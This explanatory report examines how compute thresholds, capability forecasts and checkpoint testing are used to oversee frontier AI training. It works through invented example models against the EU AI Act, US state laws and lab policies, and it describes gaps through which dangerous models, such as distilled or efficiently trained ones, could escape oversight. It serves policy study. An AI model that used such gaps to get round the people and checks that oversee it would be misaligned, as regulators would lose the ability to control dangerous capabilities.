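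Eventually the limit would have to cover home computers. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so a home computer with enough memory could perform 10^21 FLOP in roughly one to four months. If training became ten times more efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^21 in four years. If it became three times more efficient each year, that would take a little over eight years. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. Without them, home computers would need monitoring, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong to attempt.

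## How does a compute threshold trigger a capability evaluation?

The compute thresholds now in law trigger duties but do not cap training. Transformer describes the idea behind them as a two-stage system, in which regulators test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for dangerous capabilities, then restrict models only on the basis of their test results.

Heim and Koessler would let the stages overlap a little. A regulator could require precautions for every model above the threshold, as long as it can lift them for models that turn out not to need them. Strong security could then protect the weights during the months before testing is finished.

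### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has the most elaborate version of this design. Its stricter duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The legal test under Article 51 is whether a model is at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet it.

Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, describes training compute as one of several approximations for capability. It also says that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. The Commission must adjust the threshold or add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary, and it can do so without a new law. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

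The European Commission's guidelines use a much lower threshold to help determine which models count as general-purpose. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather does not count, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission, normally before training. If a developer does not, the Commission can classify the model itself, and the developer risks a fine, according to the guidelines. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category.

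### From notice to outcome

Suppose a developer plans to train a model called Kestrel, with 200 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens of text. At six operations per parameter per token, the run will take 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer settles the plan and reserves its chips on 1 March, so it has two weeks, until 15 March, to notify the Commission. In the notice, the developer gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the calculation.

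The developer thinks Kestrel will be unremarkable and tries to rebut the presumption. It has trained several small trial models, and their results suggest that Kestrel will score 65% on a programming test where the leading models score 90%. The guidelines also strongly advise developers to describe the model's design, data, training methods and expected use of tools. The Commission weighs all this together with how far the model exceeds the threshold, and Kestrel exceeds it threefold. The developer's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Before rejecting them, officials must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply.

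If the Commission accepts the arguments, Kestrel leaves the category on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. For example, if a checkpoint in August scored 88% on the programming test, the forecast would look badly wrong and the Commission could reverse its decision.

If the Commission rejects the arguments, the stricter duties apply, but their start date is disputable. The presumption in Article 51 concerns compute already used, and the guidelines say the duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition. On that reading, Kestrel's duties would begin around 1 July, when its 90-day run, which starts on 1 June, passes 10^25 FLOP. But the guidelines also say developers should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which they date from the start of the large pre-training run. The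 guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, so a cautious developer would begin on 1 June.

| Date | Event | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Developer reserves the chips | Estimate the training compute |
| 15 March | Two weeks have passed | File the notice, with any rebuttal |
| 1 June | Pre-training starts | Assess risks and protect the model, on the wider reading |
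| About 1 July | Compute used passes 10^25 FLOP | Assess risks and protect the model, on any reading |
| End of August | Pre-training ends | Test thoroughly before key decisions |
| October | Release | Keep assessing risks and report serious incidents |

The threshold mainly triggers evaluations by the developer. Article 55 requires tests that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It also requires the developer to assess risks that may come from the model's development, not only risks from customers' use.

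The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may then run its own evaluation but does not have to. Article 92 allows an evaluation if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation. The Office can hire outside experts and, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* summary, request access to the model's source code or to the model through an online interface. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that evaluation can take place before release, though it is less clear how far the Act covers models that nobody intends to sell.

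Suppose the Office's testers find in September that Kestrel can break into well-defended networks. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. It would probably start with a technical "compliance dialogue". In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers, which it gained on 2 August 2026, for cases where dialogue fails. In this example, the developer responds by adding safeguards and releases Kestrel in October.

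### A capable model below the line

Another company trains a model called Wren on text that Kestrel generated, then uses reinforcement learning to make it better at programming. The two steps use a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Wren nevertheless matches the best models in the world at hacking and most other tasks.

The total includes the compute that Kestrel used to write the text, because Recital 111 counts generating synthetic data, but it excludes the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Kestrel. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points to this gap in the guidelines.

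In principle, Wren is still in the stricter category, because the legal test is capability and Wren passes it. But according to the guidelines, only compute can trigger the duty to notify until the Commission adopts other benchmarks. In September 2026, Slaughter and May were still urging the Commission to consider doing so. Wren's developer may therefore have all the duties of a developer of a systemic-risk model without having to tell anyone that the model exists.

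The Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
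- the number of registered end-users

If officials knew about Wren, they could apply most of these criteria before its release. User numbers, which outsiders can observe most easily, exist only after release. If Wren comes out in October and the Commission designates it in January, the developer takes on its duties under the designation when it receives the decision, three months after release. The developer can ask for a reassessment in July at the earliest.

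Cases like Wren will become common if training keeps getting more efficient. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer could match Kestrel with less than 10^25 FLOP about six months later. At the older estimate of threefold, it would take a year. By then, Kestrel's abilities might no longer match those of the most advanced models, so a new model with the same abilities might fall outside the category. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can therefore stop being subject to the stricter rules because better models have appeared, even if the hospital's defences have not improved.

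### The American definitions

Pistillo and colleagues call President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, the first real-world example of a compute threshold. Developers had to tell the federal government about any model they were training, or planning to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23 operations, on the theory that a small specialised model could be dangerous too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

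California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" by the same figure of 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. The law covers a company once it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. If the company's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework that includes the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, and summarise its assessments when it releases a model. In the two-stage design, the law therefore sets the compute threshold for the first stage and lets the company write the capability test for the second.

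New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it required that the compute cost more than $100 million as well. That version also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, as Wren was, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

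| Rule | Compute line | Other conditions | First step for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer can rebut | Notice, normally before training |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Lower line for biological models | Report on planned or current training |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | More than $100 million in compute, or distillation above $5 million | Safety plan before release |

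Kestrel would be under the general compute threshold in all three American texts. Its developer would have to use more than three times as much compute to reach that threshold.

California had earlier tried to close some of the gaps with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, Pistillo and colleagues note, using more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model. Some versions of the bill also covered any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls that clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it on the grounds that the field moves too fast for a neat definition.

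### Who has to prove what

A rebuttable presumption determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If neither the Commission nor the developer can tell in March what Kestrel will be able to do, Kestrel stays in the stricter category. This partly answers the argument that a capability rule cannot apply before training. The developer has to provide evidence that the model will lack a dangerous ability, so the Commission does not have to identify that ability in a model that does not yet exist.

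That evidence will often be hard to check. Only the developer has the trial models, and it can choose to forecast the tests on which Kestrel is likely to do badly. The Commission can withdraw its acceptance if the information was misleading, but it would first have to find that out. Facts about how the developer will build the model are a better basis for a decision because an inspector can check them later. For example, the inspector can check whether the training data consisted mostly of weather records or whether reinforcement learning was left out.

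Rebuttals should also become easier for ordinary models over time. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a run that matches today's largest will be a twenty-fifth the size of the largest in two years, and its developer could fairly argue that the model is not among the most advanced. This is a reason to raise the threshold, though Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Whether to raise or lower it depends on whether a law is meant to cover the leading models or all models above a fixed level of danger. The EU's definition is based on the leading models, but much of the worry about hacking and biological weapons concerns a fixed level of danger.

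### Is the filter worth keeping?

Transformer defends compute thresholds mainly because they limit the cost of testing. Without a threshold, a regulator would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would burden start-ups far more than large companies. Alternatives such as user numbers can be measured only after release. A compute threshold also suits dangers that no model yet poses, because these will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A regulator could set the threshold just above the current generation, test the next one, and raise the threshold if it finds nothing dangerous.

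To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose developers produce 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, 30 of them above the compute threshold, and a full set of tests costs $1 million per model. Testing every model would cost $1 billion, and testing only the 30 would cost $30 million. If 12 of the models are dangerous and ten of those are above the threshold, testing only the 30 would find ten of the 12 for 3% of the cost. To find the other two, the regulator would have to spend another $970 million.

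If more efficient training leaves only six of the twelve dangerous models above the compute threshold, the filter misses half of them. The regulator could then run a quick automated test on the 970 small models. At $10,000 each, that would cost $9.7 million, and full tests of the 30 highest scorers would cost another $30 million. The quick test need not be precise, but this approach works only if it ranks models reasonably well.

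Slaughter and May argue that the European threshold could be both too wide and too narrow. As developers train more large models, the Commission may have more than it can supervise. But specialised models for biological research or for finding software flaws fall outside the systemic-risk rules if they are not general-purpose, and the Commission cannot designate them as posing systemic risk. The AI Act's list of bans is short, and extending it takes new legislation.

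These objections support adding other filters more than they support dropping the compute threshold, because a regulator has no other way to learn of a large training run before it starts.

### Does a notice restrain training?

Developers do not have to wait for an answer after giving the European notice. Recital 112 ties the notice to release, describing it as a way to help the AI Office "anticipate the placing on the market" of these models and start talking with their developers early. The recital describes early notice as especially important for models that developers plan to publish openly, because enforcement becomes harder after publication.

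The duties that apply during training probably cost little compared with a large training run. The fines for neglecting them are larger and can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. That is still small compared with the €5 billion in profit a developer might expect from a training run. More importantly, a developer that files its notice, runs the tests and takes adequate precautions owes no fine, however capable its model turns out to be.

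Losing the European market could matter more. If €1.5 billion of the expected €5 billion would come from Europe, a 20% chance of having to withdraw the model there costs the developer €300 million on average. That risk might persuade the developer to leave hacking material out of the training data, but probably not to cancel the training run. A company that never planned to sell in Europe would not face this risk.

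Enforcement is also limited. The unit that evaluates models has roughly one person for each of the 30 or so models trained above 10^25 FLOP by 2025, based on the staff size given in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission had not yet asked for official technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). Developers rely on a voluntary code of practice instead.

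In Kestrel's case, officials receive the notice 11 weeks before training begins and can use that time to ask questions and prepare tests. But under Article 93, requests for risk-reducing measures depend on the findings of an evaluation, and in those 11 weeks there is no model to evaluate. The article's other measures, such as withdrawal, concern a model's availability on the market.

Legislators could turn the notice into a permit application without changing much else. The developer would submit the same estimate and forecasts and face the same presumption, but could not start training until the Commission had accepted its arguments. The presumption would then restrain training directly, and an error in a forecast would either block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

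## Can a model's capabilities be predicted before it is trained?

How often a permit system made either mistake would depend on how well people can forecast an untrained model's capabilities. For years, developers have been able to accurately forecast a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, but a capability-based limit concerns which tasks the model can do.

### Why loss is predictable

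In pre-training, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 10%, the loss is 2.3. The average loss over a large body of text falls steadily as training compute grows. Researchers describe this fall with a formula called a scaling law, which often takes the form

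L(C) = E + A × C^(−α).

C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The developer finds E, A and α by fitting the curve to small training runs.

In an invented example, E is 1.7 and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above E, so α is about 0.155. If models trained with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP have losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19, extending the curve gives a loss of 1.87 for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The three small runs together use about a thousandth of the large run's compute.

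OpenAI used this method for GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report describes a curve fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, and the forecast was very close to the actual result.

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's programming ability. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. In another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained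 hard to predict.

### Why success at a task is harder to predict

Many tasks require a model to get a whole series of steps right. If breaking into a network takes 20 steps, and a model has the same independent chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the break-in changes as follows:

| Chance of success at one step | Chance of success at all 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
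| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If two small models get each step of a long task right 70% and 80% of the time, a developer who tests each one 50 times will more likely than not see no successes. Those results would not distinguish the two models or show that a larger one might succeed a third of the time. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models "emergent". Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring. They were probably right about many cases, but a regulator worried about hacking cares whether a model can complete a break-in, which is an all-or-nothing outcome.

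In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues examined another problem with multiple-choice tests. Loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, while the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. A model that raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40% will still choose wrongly if it assigns 45% to a wrong answer.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that as models scale, performance improves steadily on some tasks but levels off or declines on others. According to the survey of earlier work in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably, and models with nearly the same loss can have substantially different capabilities.

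### Better forecasts from small models

Recent results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) follows a simple curve as pre-training compute increases. But fitting such a curve requires small models that already get some answers right.

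Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to use models that score close to zero. They gave each model part of a worked solution and measured how its accuracy rose as they revealed more. Larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as more compute. In simplified form, their law is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

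C is the logarithm of training compute and H is the size of the hint. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the law to small models given hints of many sizes, then set H to zero to forecast how a large model would do without a hint.

They tested the method on Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. The largest solved 25.9% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The best version of the method predicted this score to within three percentage points using only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the scaling law's error only to 12 points.

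Across five families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the ordinary law predicted from two small Qwen2.5 models that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by three points.

Chance variation between training runs also makes forecasts less accurate. In the Delphi experiments, the average forecast error was 10.2 points with one run of each size, but 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over repeated runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. A developer that wants a forecast accurate enough for a permit may therefore have to train many small models more than once.

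These tests used mathematics and academic questions, not hacking or biology. The method also requires correct worked solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that testers could adapt it to longer tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they have not tried this for dangerous abilities. Replaying would not work for a kind of attack that nobody has carried out, because there would be no successful attempt to use.

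### Learning from other developers' models

A regulator usually won't have its own series of small models, but it can study models that others have published. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this in 2024 with about 100 public models. They found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this approach by estimating the differences between families directly.

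A model's combined score across many tasks is easier to forecast than its score on a single task. In 2024, Owen extrapolated results from a large collection of tasks to models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score but 18 points for individual tasks. This is a difficulty for a capability-based limit, which may concern a single ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a combined score of this kind. Epoch AI calculates it from many benchmarks, so that researchers can compare models even if they took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula behind it:

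score = σ(α × (C − D)).

In this formula, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty scores about 88%, and one ten points below it scores about 12%. The original version estimated the values of C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

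The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI also lists the test results behind the scores. GPT-5 solved 87% of the problems in a mock mathematics competition and 25% of those in FrontierMath, a much harder test. A version of GPT-4o that scores about 129 on the scale solved 6% of the competition problems and none of the FrontierMath problems.

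### How steady is the trend?

Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Epoch AI fitted a line to 13 record-setting models, the last of which came out in June 2026, and all 13 are within about 2.2 points of it. For September 2026, the line gave a score of 165 to 166, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out around then, scored 166.

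The earlier trend was much slower, at 6 points a year. A forecaster who had extended it from September 2024 to August 2025 would have expected the best model to score about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking it against later results. On three of the four measures of progress, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Forecasters could not have fitted the line for reasoning models before any of those models existed.

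Progress on the fourth measure did not speed up. That measure came from a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The gains were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer automatically. Much of hacking can also be checked this way, because an attack on a test machine either works or does not.

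A single score also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 in the latter. A high score does not guarantee success at ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

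The index would also be a difficult basis for a law because Epoch AI recalculates all scores together when it adds data, so an old model's score can change even if the model hasn't. Epoch AI also adopted a new statistical method in November 2026. A law that used the index would have to specify which version counted, or a revision could make a model illegal.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A single dangerous ability, such as hacking, can depart from a trend by months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most of the benchmarks measured exploit development, the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months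 ahead.

The UK's AI Security Institute had also found a significant improvement when it tested Mythos Preview on simulated multi-stage attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The evidence of improvement at finding new flaws is less clear. Companies that used the model reported many more flaws than usual, but they were also spending much more on the search, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

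The size of the jump was hard to see even after the model existed. Some outsiders thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they were comparing results from an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several benchmarks were also too easy to separate the best models, and Epoch AI could measure the gap properly only after researchers published harder ones. A regulator that wanted to forecast the result before training would have needed those harder tests in advance.

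The trend may be getting steeper. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the American think tank IAPS, reports that the British government thinks AI hacking capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. Over a year, they would grow eightfold instead of a little under threefold, so a forecaster who used the older rate would be badly wrong, even if no single model stood out.

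### What post-training does to a forecast

The forecasts that work best assume that the developer will train the large model the same way as the small ones. Post-training makes this assumption less likely to hold. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies that found that models with similar training compute differed greatly after post-training.

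Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth of the compute that had gone into pre-training. A perfect forecast of the pre-trained model's score would have been 10%. Epoch AI also points out that developers now use other models to write training data, grade answers and build practice tasks. Researchers know little about how much each of these methods adds, or how they work together.

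A developer could also include its planned post-training in small experiments and base its forecast on the results. But it may invent a better method in the months between getting the permit and finishing the model. A permit based on a forecast would therefore have to specify the training method as well as the compute, and the developer would need a new forecast if it changed either. Even then, customers could add tools that the forecast did not account for.

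### Leaving a margin for error

A regulator can allow for poor forecasts by refusing runs that are expected to finish close to the limit. Suppose the law forbids models above 160 on the ECI. (The best models passed that level in April 2026, so a limit adopted now would probably be higher, but the arithmetic would be the same.) Forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the regulator accepts a 5% chance that a permitted model will break the limit, the highest forecast it can allow is

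160 − 1.645 × 4 = 153.4,

because a normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations on the high side 5% of the time.

An error of 4 points is a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for late November 2026 extends about 6.1 points above the trend line, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7. That interval is for the next record-setting model, so the error for a particular training run could be larger or smaller.

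The table shows how the rule would affect 50 planned runs, ten at each forecast. Each run is more likely than not to stay within the limit.

| Forecast score | Chance of exceeding 160 | Decision | Expected number of the ten within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.6% | Allowed | 9.9 |
| 152 | 2.3% | Allowed | 9.8 |
| 154 | 6.7% | Refused | 9.3 |
| 156 | 15.9% | Refused | 8.4 |
| 158 | 30.9% | Refused | 6.9 |

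The regulator would refuse 30 runs, of which about five, on average, would have broken the limit. Of the 20 runs it allowed, an average of 0.3 would break the limit. Whether preventing five forbidden models is worth losing 25 permissible ones depends on how much harm a forbidden model could do.

Better forecasts would let the regulator refuse far fewer runs that would have stayed within the limit. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest permissible forecast would rise to 156.7. The regulator would then refuse only the ten runs forecast at 158, about eight of which would have stayed within the limit, and the expected number of breaches among the permitted runs would fall slightly.

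A 5% risk for each run can add up. If 20 developers each planned a run with a forecast of 153.4, and their errors were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one model broke the limit. To keep the total risk at 5%, the regulator would have to refuse any run forecast above about 148.8. The errors would probably not be independent, however, because a new training method could spread through the industry and make all the forecasts too low at once.

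The bell curve also understates how often large surprises have occurred. The margin of 6.6 points equals less than six months of progress at the index's recent pace, while Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in exploit development. GPT-5 scored almost 12 points above the old trend, which would happen about once in 500 forecasts if the standard deviation were 4. To allow for another surprise that large, a regulator would have to refuse all 50 runs in the table, including about 44 that would have stayed within the limit.

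## Can training be stopped when a dangerous capability appears?

A regulator that does not trust forecasts made before a run could let the run start and test the model during training. Stopping is technically easy, since engineers can halt a run at short notice and resume it later from the last checkpoint. Detecting a dangerous capability in time is much harder.

### Testing a checkpoint

Testing begins with a checkpoint. Developers save these copies anyway, because a hardware fault could otherwise destroy weeks of work.

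The testers then have to adapt the copy. A model in the middle of pre-training only continues text, so if someone tells it to break into a network, it may produce something like a forum post about network security. A short course of post-training teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Developers also tend to make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pre-training, which improves the model noticeably. A careful team therefore puts the copy through a shortened version of this phase before post-training.

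The next step is to run the tests. Automated hacking exercises may take hours, but experts who study the model's failures and build better tools for it may need weeks.

Finally, the results are compared with a threshold set in advance to decide whether the training run continues. The company currently does this itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide, and at OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders advises management.

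### A line crossed on day 41

Suppose a model called Osprey trains for 90 days. Its developer saves a copy for testing every ten days, and the tests take seven days. On day 41 Osprey becomes able to break into a well-defended network, a capability the law forbids. The copy from day 40 does not yet have this ability. The copy from day 50 does, and the developer learns this on day 57. By then Osprey has trained for 16 days beyond the limit and used 39% more compute than it had on day 41.

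The delay depends on both the interval and the length of the tests:

| Copy saved every | Tests take | Breach on day 41 discovered | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7 days | Day 57 | 17 days |
| 5 days | 7 days | Day 52 | 12 days |
| 10 days | 2 days | Day 52 | 12 days |
| 2 days | 2 days | Day 44 | 4 days |

Under the original schedule, the developer needs to set the warning line low enough that Osprey takes at least 17 days to go from there to the legal limit. If Osprey crosses the warning line on day 24, testing the day-30 copy reveals it, and the result arrives on day 37, in time to stop. If the line is set higher and Osprey doesn't cross it until day 31, the result arrives on day 47, six days too late.

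A buffer like this works only if abilities grow fairly smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposes a buffer for models that speed up AI research. Davidson considers a threefold acceleration of progress in algorithms and other software dangerous, and proposes that developers without strong protections pause at a twofold acceleration. Developers would measure progress every two months and check whether they had made three years' worth within 18 months. If a developer's training compute requirements used to halve each year, the threshold would be an eightfold fall in those requirements over 18 months. The long window makes a false alarm from a lucky streak less likely but delays the warning. In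 case the acceleration is sudden, Davidson also proposes testing directly whether a model can do AI research tasks on its own.

Anthropic has already had trouble noticing such changes in time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's share prospectus. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might identify a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

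Progress between models can also exceed a buffer. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A buffer of 0.01 would have lasted five and a half months at the old rate, but lasts only 23 days at the new one.

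### How Anthropic's policy changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so if a developer uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. The policy also set a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed the tests should need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

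For Osprey, testing at every fourfold increase in compute would be much less frequent than testing every ten days. If the developer tested it a quarter of the way through, around day 22, further compute would not trigger another test until day 90. The buffer was supposed to make this gap safe. With the same algorithms, Osprey would not reach six times the compute it had used at the first test until about day 135, after the run had ended.

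Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving how they elicited the model's capabilities. Some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the company had no method that could do so with confidence. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality.

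In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still in force in December, explains that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

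| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months | Every fourfold increase, or six months | A risk report every three to six months, with extra reports for much riskier models |
| Buffer | Sixfold | Informal estimates | No fixed size |
| Elicitation | 1% of compute | As much effort as likely adversaries would make | "Significant effort" |
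| Halt to training | If safeguards are inadequate | If safeguards are inadequate | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |

In one of those two situations, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it would delay until its own precautions were as good as theirs. If several companies are close together and one is careless, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

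A model is "highly capable" here if it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that could help make biological weapons but could not automate research would not trigger either promise. In November 2026, according to Zinner, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold, and it was still working out what the announcement implied.

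The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought it better to abandon them openly than to break them quietly. For anyone hoping to write the 2023 policy into law, the technical failures of 2024 matter more than that decision, because a law could require competitors to stop too but could not give testers a way to measure a sixfold buffer.

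### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. It requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches the Critical level while still in development, the company must have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A test result can therefore delay training, but only until OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient.

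In August 2026 OpenAI came close to applying this rule. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It was also dealing with an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff did smaller runs to check their safeguards. It also stopped much of the other work on Astra until staff could move it to more secure systems, though some training and testing continued. The company reported "great cost and delays".

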